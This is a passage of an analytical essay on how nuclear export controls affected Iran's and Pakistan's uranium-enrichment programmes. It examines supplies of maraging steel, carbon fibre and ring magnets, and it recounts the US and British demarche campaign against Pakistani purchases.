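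Perhaps the carbon-fibre bellows had failed. The institute reported in December 2021 that Iran still seemed to have difficulty making them. Iran was still deploying shorter machines that needed no bellows, and among the longer ones it concentrated on those with only one. The following July, Albright and Burkhard (2022) estimated in *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* that the IR-6 was achieving about two-thirds of its expected output in large cascades. They attributed its poor reliability to either its design or a lack of high-quality components. If the expected output was the institute's December estimate of 5.25 SWU a year, the IR-6 was producing about 3.5, slightly below the institute's figure for the older IR-2m.

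Carbon-fibre bellows seem to have been a usable but troublesome substitute for high-strength steel ones. They apparently worked well enough in the IR-4. The IR-6 performed poorly, but the reports on it do not indicate how much of this was due to the bellows. In April 2021 Iran chose the IR-4 and IR-6 to enrich uranium to 60%, although it had more experience with the IR-1 and IR-2m. It later installed thousands more IR-4s and IR-6s.

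Another possibility is that Iran had found more steel. Metal bellows for a test need very little of it, so the change in January 2021 is poor evidence of a restored supply, and the later growth of the IR-2m is better evidence. When Iran announced the six extra cascades in 2022, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2022), in *Iran's Latest Advanced Centrifuge Deployment*, could not tell whether the machines were new or had come out of storage. Only new ones would mean that Iran had overcome its difficulty with maraging-steel parts. By May 2025 Iran had about 7,060 IR-2m machines installed by Iran Watch's estimate, up from just over 1,000 in 2021, and they made up almost half of its installed advanced centrifuges. Storage is not a plausible source for the roughly 6,000 added machines, and if they did come from storage, Iran must have had the steel for them earlier than anyone supposed. Iran had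 therefore found enough maraging steel to build the IR-2m on a large scale, unless it had quietly changed that machine's bellows as well.

The change may also reflect a design preference. Steel bellows are easier to make than carbon-fibre ones, so an engineer who could get the steel might choose it even if carbon-fibre bellows worked. The plan to reinforce the metal with carbon fibre suggests a new design, which Iran could have tested as an improvement without having given up on the old one. But this preference is hard to separate from the trouble with carbon fibre, because the difficulty of making carbon-fibre bellows would be a reason to prefer steel.

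Iran most likely adopted carbon-fibre bellows because it was short of steel, found them difficult, and returned to metal when it had some steel to work with or expected to get more. The trouble with carbon fibre would explain the tests in 2021, and a better supply of steel would explain the growth of the IR-2m after 2022. If so, the control mainly affected the IR-6's output. Iran got the machine into service, but with a part that its engineers would probably not have chosen freely. However, this account relies largely on analysis by one institute, whose reports build on one another. The IAEA's inspections independently confirm that Iran made metal bellows and how its numbers of machines grew, but they do not establish the reasons for either.

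### Where Iran's steel comes from

By 2025 Iran had evidently solved its steel problem, but it is unclear whether it made the steel or imported it. A 2011 United Nations report listed "choke point" items that Iran needed for its centrifuge programme but could not produce at home, including materials for building the machines. In 2021 Voûte and Lincy judged that these items were probably no longer choke points, and reported that several organisations in Iran were running production lines for maraging steel. In 2022 Burkhard and Albright still called it a public mystery whether Iran could make high-grade maraging steel or had found a foreign supplier willing to defy sanctions. The two accounts are compatible if the Iranian production lines were making a lower grade.

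The IAEA cannot tell from its records of parts whether Iran imports its high-strength steel or makes its own. According to *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter*, by Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, the agency lost the ability to monitor centrifuge manufacturing in 2021 and has since said that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many rotors and bellows Iran has produced. If the steel is imported, better enforcement could in principle still slow Iran's production of IR-2ms. If Iran makes its own, suppliers would have to look instead to the equipment and raw materials that its steelworks use.

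## Carbon fibre and composite rotors

Iran also responded to its trouble with steel by building rotors that needed much less of it. By August 2013 it had installed about 1,000 machines with carbon-fibre tubes at its main plant, even though the stronger grades of carbon fibre were on the NSG's dual-use list and the UN had banned their supply to Iran. Iran had got around the control on steel by switching to another controlled material, which it evidently found easier to obtain or work with.

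### Why Iran gave up the steel rotor

In early 2002, Iran's atomic energy organisation hired the owner of a private company in Tehran to develop a P-2 centrifuge from drawings that Khan's network had supplied in the mid-1990s. According to the IAEA (2004), he judged Iran incapable of making the design's maraging-steel cylinders with bellows, so he replaced the steel rotor with a short one made of carbon composite, in which resin binds carbon fibres together. He made seven of these rotors and ran some mechanical tests on them without uranium. His contract ended in March 2003, but he continued the work by himself until June.

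The bellows seems to have been the main obstacle. In *Iran Installing More Advanced Centrifuges at Natanz Pilot Enrichment Plant*, Albright and Shire (2008) explained that the P-2's bellows is thinner and harder to make than the P-1's. They added that a carbon-fibre tube costs less than a steel one, but this probably mattered little to Iran, as the Institute for Science and International Security later judged that cost did not seem to constrain Iran's centrifuge programme.

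This is the clearest known case of a state redesigning a centrifuge around a part it could not get. Outsiders usually have to guess a designer's reasons from the finished machine, but this designer told inspectors which part he thought Iran could not make and what he had made instead. Iran later handed over the contract and his report, which appeared to confirm what he had done.

But he was explaining a manufacturing problem, and a workshop with plenty of maraging steel might still have failed to make the bellows. Supplier controls mattered because they restricted finished rotors as well as steel. If Iran could have bought rotors openly, its lack of skill would not have held it back.

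Iran might also have moved to carbon fibre without any controls, as Urenco did. Its later choices suggest this is true of the tubes but not the bellows. It returned to steel bellows in the IR-2m. But none of the models it later installed in large numbers has steel tubes, even though by 2025 it had enough steel for thousands of bellows. Carbon-fibre tubes were probably an improvement that Iran would have wanted eventually, and the difficulty with steel gave it a reason to adopt them early.

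The redesign's effect on output is less clear. Albright and Shire expected the short rotor to match a full P-2, at about 5 SWU a year, because carbon fibre would let it spin faster. Voûte and Lincy instead describe it as a slower machine, which fits better with Iran's apparent decision to stop testing the IR-2 in 2010, although by then Iran also had the longer IR-2m to work on. By the estimates they cite, even the IR-2m produces only about 3 to 4 SWU a year, against 5 to 6 for the P-2. The P-2 figure may be nominal, but there is little sign that the better material gave Iran a better machine than the P-2, which it had been unable to copy.

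### Imports and the 2011 "bottleneck"

Carbon fibre has far more buyers than centrifuge-grade steel. Manufacturers use it in aircraft, missiles, golf clubs and fishing rods, and the NSG does not control the weaker grades. A licensing official therefore has more legitimate orders to sort through.

Iran made its first composite rotors at home but needed foreign fibre. In February 2008 Albright and Shire expected that it would have to import carbon fibre to install the IR-2 in large numbers. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported that Iran kept buying fibre after the UN ban, presumably through middlemen, and did not disclose its source. Voûte and Lincy found that Iran sought high-grade fibre abroad until at least 2013, along with the machines that wind fibre into tubes and other shapes.

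In August 2011 Iran's defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, opened what Iranian media called the country's first carbon-fibre production line. He said foreign restrictions had made the material hard to get and caused a "bottleneck" in the production of "advanced and smart defense systems". He also claimed Iran had mastered the whole production process.

The statement is useful evidence because governments under sanctions rarely admit that a control has hurt them, but it is weaker evidence about centrifuges. The Iran Times pointed out that Vahidi had not mentioned centrifuges. His examples included heat shields for rocket nozzles, fighter jet parts and materials for missile motors. A minister opening a new factory also has an incentive to exaggerate the problem it is supposed to solve. Some observers suspected that the announcement was a ruse to make illicit purchases easier by suggesting that Iran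 no longer needed them.

The restrictions probably made carbon fibre scarce in Iran. If missile and centrifuge builders drew on the same imports, the shortage would have affected both, but Vahidi's remarks do not show that it delayed any centrifuges. Iran completed its pilot cascade of IR-2ms that October, only two months after the line opened, so it must already have had the fibre for most of them.

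### Production or conversion

Manufacturers make carbon fibre from another fibre, called the precursor, which is usually made from a polymer named polyacrylonitrile. They heat the precursor in a series of furnaces until it is mostly carbon, then treat its surface and wind it onto spools. A factory that buys its precursor and does only these later steps is converting fibre. To produce carbon fibre from scratch, a country also has to make the precursor.

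Vahidi's successor, Hossein Dehghan, opened a second plant on 11 March 2015. King's College London's *Iran's second 'carbon fibre production plant' revealed* (2015) compared state-media pictures of it with 2011 footage of the first plant. Both sites appeared to have equipment for converting precursor into carbon fibre, but the images showed none for making the precursor itself. King's suggested that "conversion plants" might be a more accurate name, and thought Iran probably still relied on imported precursor.

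The fibre also seemed to be the wrong grade for centrifuges. The UN's panel of experts on Iran had shown the 2011 footage to outside specialists, who noticed outdated equipment and judged the product unsuitable for Iranian centrifuges. According to media reports, the second plant could make 150 tonnes a year of a grade suited to missile and aircraft parts. King's understood that the IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges used a stronger grade, and expected Iran to keep preferring fibre from established Western and Japanese manufacturers.

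An assessment based on television pictures can easily miss something, since Iran might have been making precursor at another site or not wanted to show its best equipment. The evidence on the fibre's grade is a little firmer, because Iranian officials had no obvious reason to let the media understate what their new plant could do.

If these judgements are right, Iran built its first large group of carbon-fibre centrifuges almost entirely from imported material. Each IR-2m contains two carbon-fibre tubes, so the machines in place by August 2013 needed about 2,000 tubes. The 2011 line apparently could not supply suitable fibre, and the second plant had not yet opened. The UN ban may have slowed Iran's purchases or raised their price, but Iran still obtained enough fibre for about 2,000 tubes, some of it perhaps before the ban.

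The case also shows why claims of indigenous production need checking at each stage. By 2003 Iran could make the tubes itself but depended on foreign fibre, and when it began making fibre, it apparently depended on foreign precursor. Suppliers could also restrict the precursor, polyacrylonitrile, but they would have to distinguish the specialised grades from the very common material used in acrylic textiles.

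### Rotor production and sanctions since 2015

The 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors a better view of Iran's rotor production for a few years. In June 2017, according to Voûte and Lincy, the IAEA reported that Iran was using carbon fibre to make centrifuges. In September 2019 it reported that Iran was also using fibre that was not under IAEA safeguards, which could have been newly imported, made in Iran or taken from an older stock.

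In July 2018 Iran also announced a new factory that it said could make rotors for up to 60 IR-6 machines a day. At that rate it could have made enough for 1,000 machines in 17 days, yet three years later it had produced only a few hundred IR-6s. The nuclear agreement explains some of the shortfall, but Iran had been breaching it since 2019.

Assembly was also slow. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (June 2022) estimated from Iranian footage and recent deployments that the site could assemble between a few hundred and several hundred advanced centrifuges a year. An earlier centre could assemble several thousand. Either the rotor factory was working far below its claimed rate, or Iran could make tubes faster than it could assemble them into working centrifuges. In the second case, tighter controls on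 carbon fibre would have added little delay.

No reliable count of rotors exists after early 2021, when the IAEA began to lose its ability to monitor centrifuge manufacturing. Iran removed the agency's cameras from a workshop at Karaj after an apparent sabotage attempt that June, then refused to let the agency replace them. By May 2025 Iran had installed thousands more machines with carbon-fibre tubes, so it had evidently found enough suitable fibre. The following month Israel said it had bombed a centrifuge production facility in Tehran, according to the news site SpaceWar.

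The best recent evidence about Iran's carbon-fibre supply comes from its missile programme. On 14 May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on six people and twelve organisations in Iran and China, accusing them of supporting an effort by Iran's Revolutionary Guards to make carbon fibre in Iran for intercontinental ballistic missiles (reported in Tampa Free Press, *U.S. Sanctions Individuals And Entities Supporting Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*). The State Department said the same day that they had helped to supply finished carbon fibre, precursors and manufacturing equipment (Iran Watch, *Imposing Sanctions on China- and Iran-based Entities and Individuals*, 2025).

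These accusations come from a government that was putting pressure on Iran. They concern missiles, and the atomic energy organisation may have had its own suppliers. But if the accusations are accurate, an important part of Iran's carbon-fibre industry was still importing material at every stage almost fourteen years after Vahidi claimed that the country had mastered the process. That would support the cautious assessment by King's.

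An earlier American announcement, *Treasury Targets Multiple Procurement Networks Supporting Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Programs* (March 2024), connects the trade more directly to centrifuges. The U.S. Department of the Treasury accused three networks of buying carbon fibre, resins and other goods for several Iranian customers. Most were missile or defence organisations, but one was the company that makes Iran's centrifuges. The summary of the case does not match goods to customers, so the fibre may have gone only to the other customers.

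Iran has also continued to import carbon fibre, or at least to try. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury accused a Chinese company of supplying, or attempting to supply, carbon fibre and other aerospace materials worth millions of dollars for Iran's missile programme. This helps to reconcile Iran's dependence on imports with Voûte and Lincy's judgement in 2021 that such materials were probably no longer choke points, because a state can depend on foreign fibre for decades without losing time if someone keeps selling it.

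### How long the switch took

Inspectors' reports support most of the dates after 2007, but the earlier ones rest largely on what Iran told the IAEA.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran receives the P-2 drawings | 1994–1996 | Iranian statements that differ by a year or two |
| First declared composite rotors | 2002–2003 | Iran's account, supported by the contract and the contractor's report, but the IAEA suspected earlier work |
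| IR-2 under test at Natanz | Early 2008 | IAEA reports |
| Full pilot cascade of IR-2ms | October 2011 | IAEA reports |
| About 1,000 IR-2ms installed at the main plant | February–August 2013 | IAEA reports |
| IR-2ms first producing enriched uranium for Iran's stockpile | By November 2020 | IAEA report |

The date of the first rotor is the least certain. In June 2004 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) explained why its centrifuge experts were sceptical. Iran had gone to some expense to get the P-2 drawings and had capable engineers, yet it claimed to have left the design alone until 2001 and then to have bought parts, made the remaining components and tested the machine in less than a year. By November the agency was still not satisfied, particularly because the contractor had adapted the design so soon after supposedly first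 seeing it.

Iran also changed its account of where it made the rotors. It first named the private company's workshop in Tehran, then acknowledged that the work had taken place at a state defence industry site. The rotors existed by mid-2003, but Iran could have made its first one several years earlier.

Accounts differ on when Iran first needed a replacement for the steel rotor. Iran told the IAEA that it had put the P-2 aside because it was short of specialists, its atomic energy organisation had changed management, and problems with the P-1 came first. If this is true, Iran did not need a P-2 rotor until about 2002 and had a composite one within roughly a year, so the control on steel would have done little to delay the first rotor. If Iran had instead been working on the P-2 in secret since the mid-1990s, it could have spent up to eight years looking for a rotor it could make.

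Iran took about ten more years to get from its first declared rotors to a large number of machines in 2013. It suspended work for about two and a half of those years, between mid-2003 and early 2006. In the other seven or eight, it had to develop a longer machine, learn to make it reliably, and find enough carbon fibre and bellows steel.

Even near the end of this period, Iran progressed more slowly than outside experts expected. After Iran finished installing the pilot cascade, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* estimated that Iran could finish demonstrating the machines within six to nine months. Iran began installing them at the main plant about sixteen months after the pilot cascade was full.

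Iran had about 1,000 IR-2m machines in place in 2013, but for most of the years that followed, its agreements with other governments kept it from using them for production. The seven years before the IR-2m began adding to Iran's stockpile are therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to obtain carbon fibre. The better estimate of the time from first rotors to serial use is about ten years, or seven to eight without the suspension. A shortage of fibre could account for anywhere from almost none of that time to several years of it, because Iran has never disclosed when it obtained the fibre for those first 1,000 machines.

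## Ring magnets

Ring magnets are a weaker chokepoint than centrifuge-grade steel or the stronger grades of carbon fibre. The P-1, the P-2 and Iran's copies need them for the upper bearing, but many companies make similar magnets, and ordinary manufacturers use them in large numbers. Pakistan and Iran both looked for magnets abroad, and neither seems to have been delayed much by a shortage of them. Each centrifuge needs a fixed number of magnets, so the size of an order roughly indicates how many centrifuges the buyer plans to build.

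### Why magnets are hard to restrict

The physicist Yousaf Butt pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2013 that loudspeakers have contained ceramic ring magnets for more than half a century (highlights in Kearney, 2013, *Iran centrifuge magnet story technically questionable*). In an interview with Ramsey, *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, he listed other uses, including electric motors, car radiator fans and military field telephones. A licensing official who sees an order for ring magnets therefore has little reason to think of centrifuges first.

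The NSG tries to separate the two kinds of customer by controlling only magnets above a certain strength. *Ring Magnets* (Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis, 2013) explains that NSG members negotiate such thresholds as a compromise between restricting sensitive technology and allowing normal trade. The compromise is particularly awkward for a machine as old as the IR-1, which can apparently use magnets weaker than the threshold. Lowering the threshold to cover those magnets would also bring a large part of the ordinary trade under control.

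NSG members have also agreed to refuse exports of unlisted goods if they have reason to believe the goods are meant for a nuclear weapons programme. This "catch-all" rule covers weak magnets in principle, but it applies only if someone suspects the order. Blackford noted that each government decides for itself whether a dual-use export is too risky, and that governments with weaker intelligence services may lack the information to justify a refusal.

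A centrifuge builder cannot use just any loudspeaker magnet, so the supply is limited. When Pakistan tried to buy magnets in Germany in 1991, it specified their dimensions very precisely, which would have ruled out some makers. But a buyer needs only one capable company, and there are far more candidates for magnets than for rotor-grade maraging steel.

### How Pakistan and Iran obtained them

The 1991 attempt failed. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis base their account of it on a 1995 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that Pakistan had approached a magnet company in Bonn and had at first named Telephone Industries as the customer. By 1992, on the Western estimates given earlier, Pakistan could already produce at least 9,000 SWU a year, so it must have had magnets for well over a thousand machines. In 1995 a Chinese state-owned company reportedly sold Khan's laboratory 5,000 ring magnets for about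 $70,000, according to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*. The Hoover Institution says both governments deny the sale.

If Pakistan found no other magnets between the two orders, the refusal in Germany could have delayed the expansion of its plant by up to four years. The actual delay was probably shorter, since Pakistan could have had magnets in stock or bought others unnoticed. The later purchase suggests that Pakistan still preferred foreign magnets well over a decade after it first had working centrifuges, either because it could not make suitable ones or because buying them was easier.

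Iran at first denied importing any parts for the P-2. In 2004 it acknowledged to the IAEA that it had bought some P-2 magnets from Asian suppliers. It also said that the private company working on the machine had asked a European middleman about another 4,000, none of which arrived. The company's owner admitted hinting that he might want even more later, and said he did so to make the business look attractive.

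This contractor had declared making seven composite rotors. Even if each needed two magnets, he would have needed only 14. His explanation accounted for the larger orders he had hinted at, but not for the 4,000. The IAEA asked Iran how such purchases fitted with what it had described as a small research programme.

Some evidence suggests that Iran could make its own magnets. Butt told Ramsey that an Iranian company, Taban, advertised ceramic permanent magnets on its website. This shows that Iran had a magnet industry, but not that Taban's magnets were good enough for a centrifuge or that the atomic energy organisation ever bought them. It also has little bearing on the P-2, because the magnets Pakistan had sought for that machine were a metal alloy, not ceramic.

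The number of machines Iran built is better evidence that it had enough magnets. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, each IR-1 contains two magnets, so the 18,000 or more in place by November 2013 contained at least 36,000. The documented purchases account for only a small part of these. Iran must have made the rest, bought them without attracting attention, or both, so the supplier controls had not kept it from obtaining them.

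### The inquiry for 100,000 magnets

On 13 February 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security published *Ring Magnets for IR-1 Centrifuges*, by its founder, David Albright. He had found a message from late 2011 on a Chinese commercial website in which an Iranian trading company asked for 100,000 ring magnets. According to Rediff (2013), the institute and an unnamed European government had concluded that the magnets matched those in the IR-1. The institute inferred that Iran intended to "greatly expand" its number of IR-1s (quoted in The Jerusalem Post).

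Newspapers repeated the story with increasing certainty. In the Washington Post article *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion*, Warrick (2013) reported that researchers had obtained "purchase orders", but acknowledged that it was unclear whether the attempt had succeeded. Butt objected that there were no purchase orders, only an inquiry on a website, which he considered one step above a Google search. He said the inquiry did not mention money, delivery dates or letters of credit.

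The newspaper's ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, largely agreed about the wording. In an email that Butt (2014) reproduces in *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?*, he wrote that the company certainly seemed to be looking for magnets, but that he was not sure he would call this placing an order. He was also wary of such stories appearing just before nuclear talks.

Other doubts concerned the magnets themselves. Common Dreams (2013) carried Butt's argument that it made little sense to order ceramic magnets of "almost exactly" the right size. Ceramic is brittle and hard to reshape, so a buyer who needed 100,000 of them for a fast-spinning machine would normally ask for the exact dimensions. The message was also surprisingly open for a secret purchase, introducing the buyer as a great factory in the south of Iran that needed the magnets for a new project.

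Despite both points, the magnets could have been for centrifuges. The institute thought Iran could use them after minor changes to the bearing, and a company asking for goods below the NSG threshold had less reason to hide. But the institute withheld the dimensions to avoid spreading sensitive information, so outsiders could not check the match.

Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis could check the magnets' strength because Albright had accidentally left the figure in the published document. It was well below the NSG threshold, and some commentators inferred from this that the magnets were unsuitable for centrifuges. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis compared them with the magnets that Pakistan had tried to buy in Germany for the P-2, which had also been below the threshold. They concluded that the Iranian request was consistent with a first-generation machine such as the IR-1, though other uses remained possible.

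Butt accepted that magnets of this strength could work in an IR-1 and said the story was not necessarily wrong, so he disagreed with the institute mostly about how likely it was that these were meant for centrifuges, given the other uses of such magnets. It counts in the institute's favour that Canada sanctioned the trading company in 2012, before the inquiry became public, for supporting sensitive nuclear activities in Iran. However, Canada never said publicly what the company had done, and the company may have had other customers.

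An Iranian company probably asked for 100,000 magnets that would have worked in an IR-1 centrifuge. It is plausible, and given the sanctions perhaps even likely, that the magnets were meant for centrifuges, but nobody has shown this or shown that any were delivered.

### How many centrifuges they would supply

Space Daily reported from the institute's figures that 100,000 magnets would be enough for 50,000 centrifuges, at two magnets per machine. This is a maximum, because some magnets would break and Iran would presumably keep others as spares. Pexton also asked how the request related to Stuxnet, the computer worm that had damaged many of Iran's first-generation centrifuges. If Iran wanted to repair or replace old machines, it would have fewer magnets left for expansion.

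The calculations below assume 0.8 SWU a year for each IR-1. The shares for spares and replacements are invented.

| What happens to the 100,000 magnets | Additional IR-1s | Additional SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| All go into additional machines | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| A quarter go to breakages and spares | 37,500 | 30,000 |
| 36,000 replace the magnets in 18,000 existing machines | 32,000 | 25,600 |

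Even the lowest figure, 50,000 machines, would have been a very large expansion. Physics Today's *Iran attempted large scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013) described it as more than five times the number Iran then had, which implies fewer than 10,000. That is hard to reconcile with the 18,000 or more installed nine months later, in November, unless the magazine was counting only machines in operation. The lowest figure is a little under three times the November total.

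However, the IAEA had already reported in November 2004 that Iran planned to install over 50,000 P-1 (IR-1) machines in the main plant at Natanz. The match between that plan and the 100,000 magnets makes it somewhat more likely that the magnets were meant for centrifuges, although both are round numbers that could agree by chance. The 2004 report also weakens the institute's inference, since the inquiry may have shown only that Iran had not given up a plan it had disclosed years before.

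By late 2011 that plan was also beginning to look outdated, because Iran had just completed its pilot cascade of IR-2ms, and 8,000 to 10,000 of those would provide the same 40,000 SWU a year as 50,000 IR-1s. If the magnets were for the IR-1, Iran may have doubted that it could build the newer machine in large numbers, or the people buying parts for the old plant may have kept working from their original list.

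### What a large foreign order shows

Iran could probably make at least some ring magnets itself, although its foreign inquiry may mean that it could not. It had a domestic producer of ceramic magnets and had already equipped thousands of IR-1s. Unless all of those centrifuges contained imported magnets, Iran had some ability to make its own. The evidence that it depended on imports is stronger for the P-2, for which Iran admitted importing magnets and then looked for thousands more.

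Price may have mattered too. A Chinese company that already made loudspeaker magnets could probably supply 100,000 ring magnets more cheaply and easily than an Iranian workshop could. Butt suggested that the message might have been only a way to check prices. A state that can make a part may still import it when foreign sellers are willing, so buying abroad is weak evidence that the state cannot make the part itself.

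The quantity fits stockpiling rather well. Khan's laboratory reportedly paid about $14 per magnet. At that price, 100,000 would cost $1.4 million, which is little for a national enrichment programme. Iran could have bought magnets for machines it did not expect to build for years, so that a later refusal would cause no delay. In that case, the order would be a poor guide to how soon Iran meant to expand.

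Refusing the magnets would have slowed the plant in the short term only if Iran needed them soon and could not make them. The inquiry alone does not show whether either was true, and evidence that would help, such as how fast Iran was making its own magnets, is not public.

### Delay and intelligence compared

Magnet controls probably caused little delay in either country. Other sellers were available, a stockpile of magnets was cheap, and both programmes had centrifuges running while they were still looking for magnets abroad. Pakistan's attempt to obtain magnets in 1991 is consistent with a delay of a few years in expansion, but there is no direct evidence of such a delay.

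Magnets may be more useful for estimating the size of a programme. A tonne of steel or a spool of carbon fibre could go into many products, and the number of centrifuges it would make depends on the design and on how much the workshop wastes. A number of magnets is easier to convert into a number of centrifuges, provided that the analyst knows the design and has good reason to think that the customer builds centrifuges. The ordinary uses that make magnets hard to control also make it hard to tell whether a customer builds centrifuges.

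*Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) recommends that governments keep watch lists of important goods and look for suspicious combinations. Companies can report odd requests, and governments can use the reports to learn about a programme's needs and plans or to set up sting operations. A request for 100,000 magnets would be much more informative if the same network were also asking for aluminium tubes and bellows on a similar scale. The recommendation is sensible, but it depends on governments sharing what they know. NSG members tell one another about suspicious buyers and purchasing patterns, yet Blackford still counted a lack of information-sharing among the system's six major problems.

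The request for 4,000 magnets in the early 2000s was useful as intelligence because it gave inspectors a specific reason to question Iran's claim that its P-2 work was small, and the contractor had to explain himself. It was a poor guide to how many machines Iran would build. At two magnets each, 4,000 would have supplied 2,000 centrifuges, but ten years later Iran had only about 1,000 IR-2ms, the machine it had developed from the P-2, at its main plant. The larger inquiry was an even worse guide, since Iran never came close to the 50,000 IR-1s those magnets would have supplied. Shortages of other parts and the 2015 agreement may explain some of the difference. But a buyer can also exaggerate to interest a seller, as the contractor said he had, so the quantity in an inquiry is better evidence of ambition than of a production schedule.

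It is not clear how much of this intelligence came from the controls. Albright found the 2011 message on a commercial website, and the IAEA did not say what had prompted its questions about the 4,000. Controls can contribute by giving sellers a reason to ask who the customer is and to report a strange answer, but they contribute nothing if the seller does not ask.

The information must also arrive in time. American intelligence intercepted details of the sale to Khan's laboratory, but according to the Hoover Institution the State Department learned of it only in December 1995 and approached the seller the following month, too late to stop the shipment. If suppliers refuse so consistently that a state learns to make its own magnets, as some analysts believe North Korea did, they no longer see its orders.

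## Pakistan's enrichment programme under supplier controls

Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts in August 1975, two years before the NSG adopted its first guidelines and more than three years before any government organised a campaign against the purchases. Pakistan had already enriched its first uranium by the time suppliers were working together, so their campaign came too late to delay the first working machine, though it could still affect the plant that followed.

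### Purchases before the controls

Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974 to offer his expertise. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), Khan got the job of translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch later that year and had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. In August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company about frequency converters (also called inverters), which supply the current that controls the speed of a centrifuge's motor. Khan's employer moved him away from enrichment work in October, as the Dutch authorities grew more suspicious. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

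The contacts may have been almost as useful as the blueprints. Without the contacts, a buyer would have had to work out which companies could make each unusual part, and any inquiry to the wrong company could have been reported to the authorities. Khan first worked under Pakistan's atomic energy commission, but he quarrelled with it, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory.

Pakistan's buyers could get much of what they needed without breaking any rule. Frequency converters, for example, also have ordinary industrial uses, so companies usually needed no nuclear export licence to sell them to Pakistan, even after the NSG published its trigger list in 1978.

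Western governments also expected Pakistan to pursue a plutonium bomb rather than a uranium one. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) describes how American intelligence made this assumption from 1974 to 1978, so American diplomats concentrated on getting France to cancel the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium. A CIA study of 26 April 1978 suggested that the odds of a Pakistani explosive programme would fall sharply without that plant, and that even a very crude device was probably many years away. By Laufer's account, Pakistan had first enriched uranium three weeks before the study.

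France cancelled the reprocessing plant contract that summer. The Americans had blocked the plutonium route they were watching, but Pakistan kept buying equipment for uranium enrichment.

### The frequency converters and Britain's approach to other suppliers

Britain had noticed some Pakistani buying in 1976, but the purpose became clear only in 1978, when customs officials detected a pattern of suspicious purchases. Pakistan had been trying to buy frequency converters from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American company. According to the National Security Archive (2011), the British government took some months to treat the problem seriously enough to act, and by then it was too late to stop one shipment. Britain did stop another sale, which Pakistan had arranged through an intermediary.

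In early November 1978, Britain told other important members of the NSG that it had found a "potentially serious loophole" in their export controls. It announced a ban on exporting frequency converters and asked the others to take "parallel steps". British officials explained that Pakistan was buying converters piecemeal and to particular specifications, which they thought pointed directly to a centrifuge plant for weapon-grade uranium.

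The United States followed on 4 November with a demarche, a formal diplomatic request, to twelve governments. It mainly concerned Pakistan's hopes of finishing the French plutonium plant on its own, but it also mentioned frequency converters and cited secret information that Pakistan was designing a nuclear explosive.

Most of the twelve agreed to help. The Netherlands, embarrassed by Khan's theft, was wholly cooperative, and Spain gave Britain a similar answer. Sweden worried about how it could control goods that were not on the NSG's list, and British diplomats suspected that it would want more specific information before it tried. The CIA, however, feared that demarches would help Pakistan work out how much American intelligence knew, which made it hard to share the details most likely to persuade a hesitant supplier.

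West Germany's doubts mattered most, more than Sweden's hesitation, because West German industry could supply so much of what a centrifuge plant needs. Hans-Werner Schlautenberger, the diplomat who dealt with the American request, doubted that Pakistan had such intentions and worried about headlines announcing a German-American nuclear boycott. He considered his country's export controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology there. His government was also reluctant to risk export business.

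Britain and the United States deliberately left out some possible suppliers. Britain had drawn up a list of countries that made, or could probably make, frequency converters. The State Department decided not to approach Israel, South Korea or Taiwan for the time being, because some of them might refuse or even tell Pakistan. Britain did not want to approach the Soviet Union because it was unsure whether Moscow cared more about non-proliferation or its relations with Pakistan. The State Department did not believe that China would help Pakistan acquire a nuclear capability. The National Security Archive calls this a serious misjudgement because, according to press reports in 2009, China's nuclear assistance to Pakistan began in 1976.

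On 5 December, about a month after the British approach, the CIA warned that efforts to stop the purchases had not been enough. Pakistan's buying network was larger and more sophisticated than the agency had thought, and the country "may succeed in acquiring the main missing components" for a significant enrichment capability. In January 1979 the agency reported that Pakistan might already have them, and that export controls could now only "marginally complicate" the programme.

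It is unclear how much difference the control on frequency converters made. The National Security Archive writes that Pakistan soon learned to copy and manufacture them, which would make them a poor chokepoint. Yet Pakistani agents were still trying to buy them abroad in 1981 and 1982. Perhaps the copies were unreliable, Pakistan could not make them fast enough for a growing plant, or imports were more convenient.

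### About 300 demarches

By August 1981 the United States had sent some 300 demarches about Pakistani purchases, or roughly two a week. In a review of the campaign that month, Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that it was meant to force Pakistan to make parts itself and so exploit its shortage of scientific, managerial and especially engineering skills.

Williamson judged the campaign "relatively successful", particularly against uranium enrichment. It had stopped Switzerland from supplying centrifuge rotors and France from supplying bellows, although 1,000 bellows got through. West Germany stopped exporting frequency converters and some other nuclear-related goods only after a series of demarches. ACDA claimed that the tighter controls had set enrichment back two years, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani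 Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*.

The blocked shipments are good evidence that the demarches changed what suppliers did, but weaker evidence of delay, because Williamson was assessing his own government's work and could count only the purchases that intelligence had detected. Some failures were also large. A thousand bellows would have been enough for at least several hundred machines. In 1980, in the middle of the campaign, Pakistan apparently began operating a uranium hexafluoride plant that a West German company had contracted to build. *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan* (Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman, 2009) gives the plant's capacity as about 200 tonnes a year, far more than Pakistan's centrifuges needed at the time.

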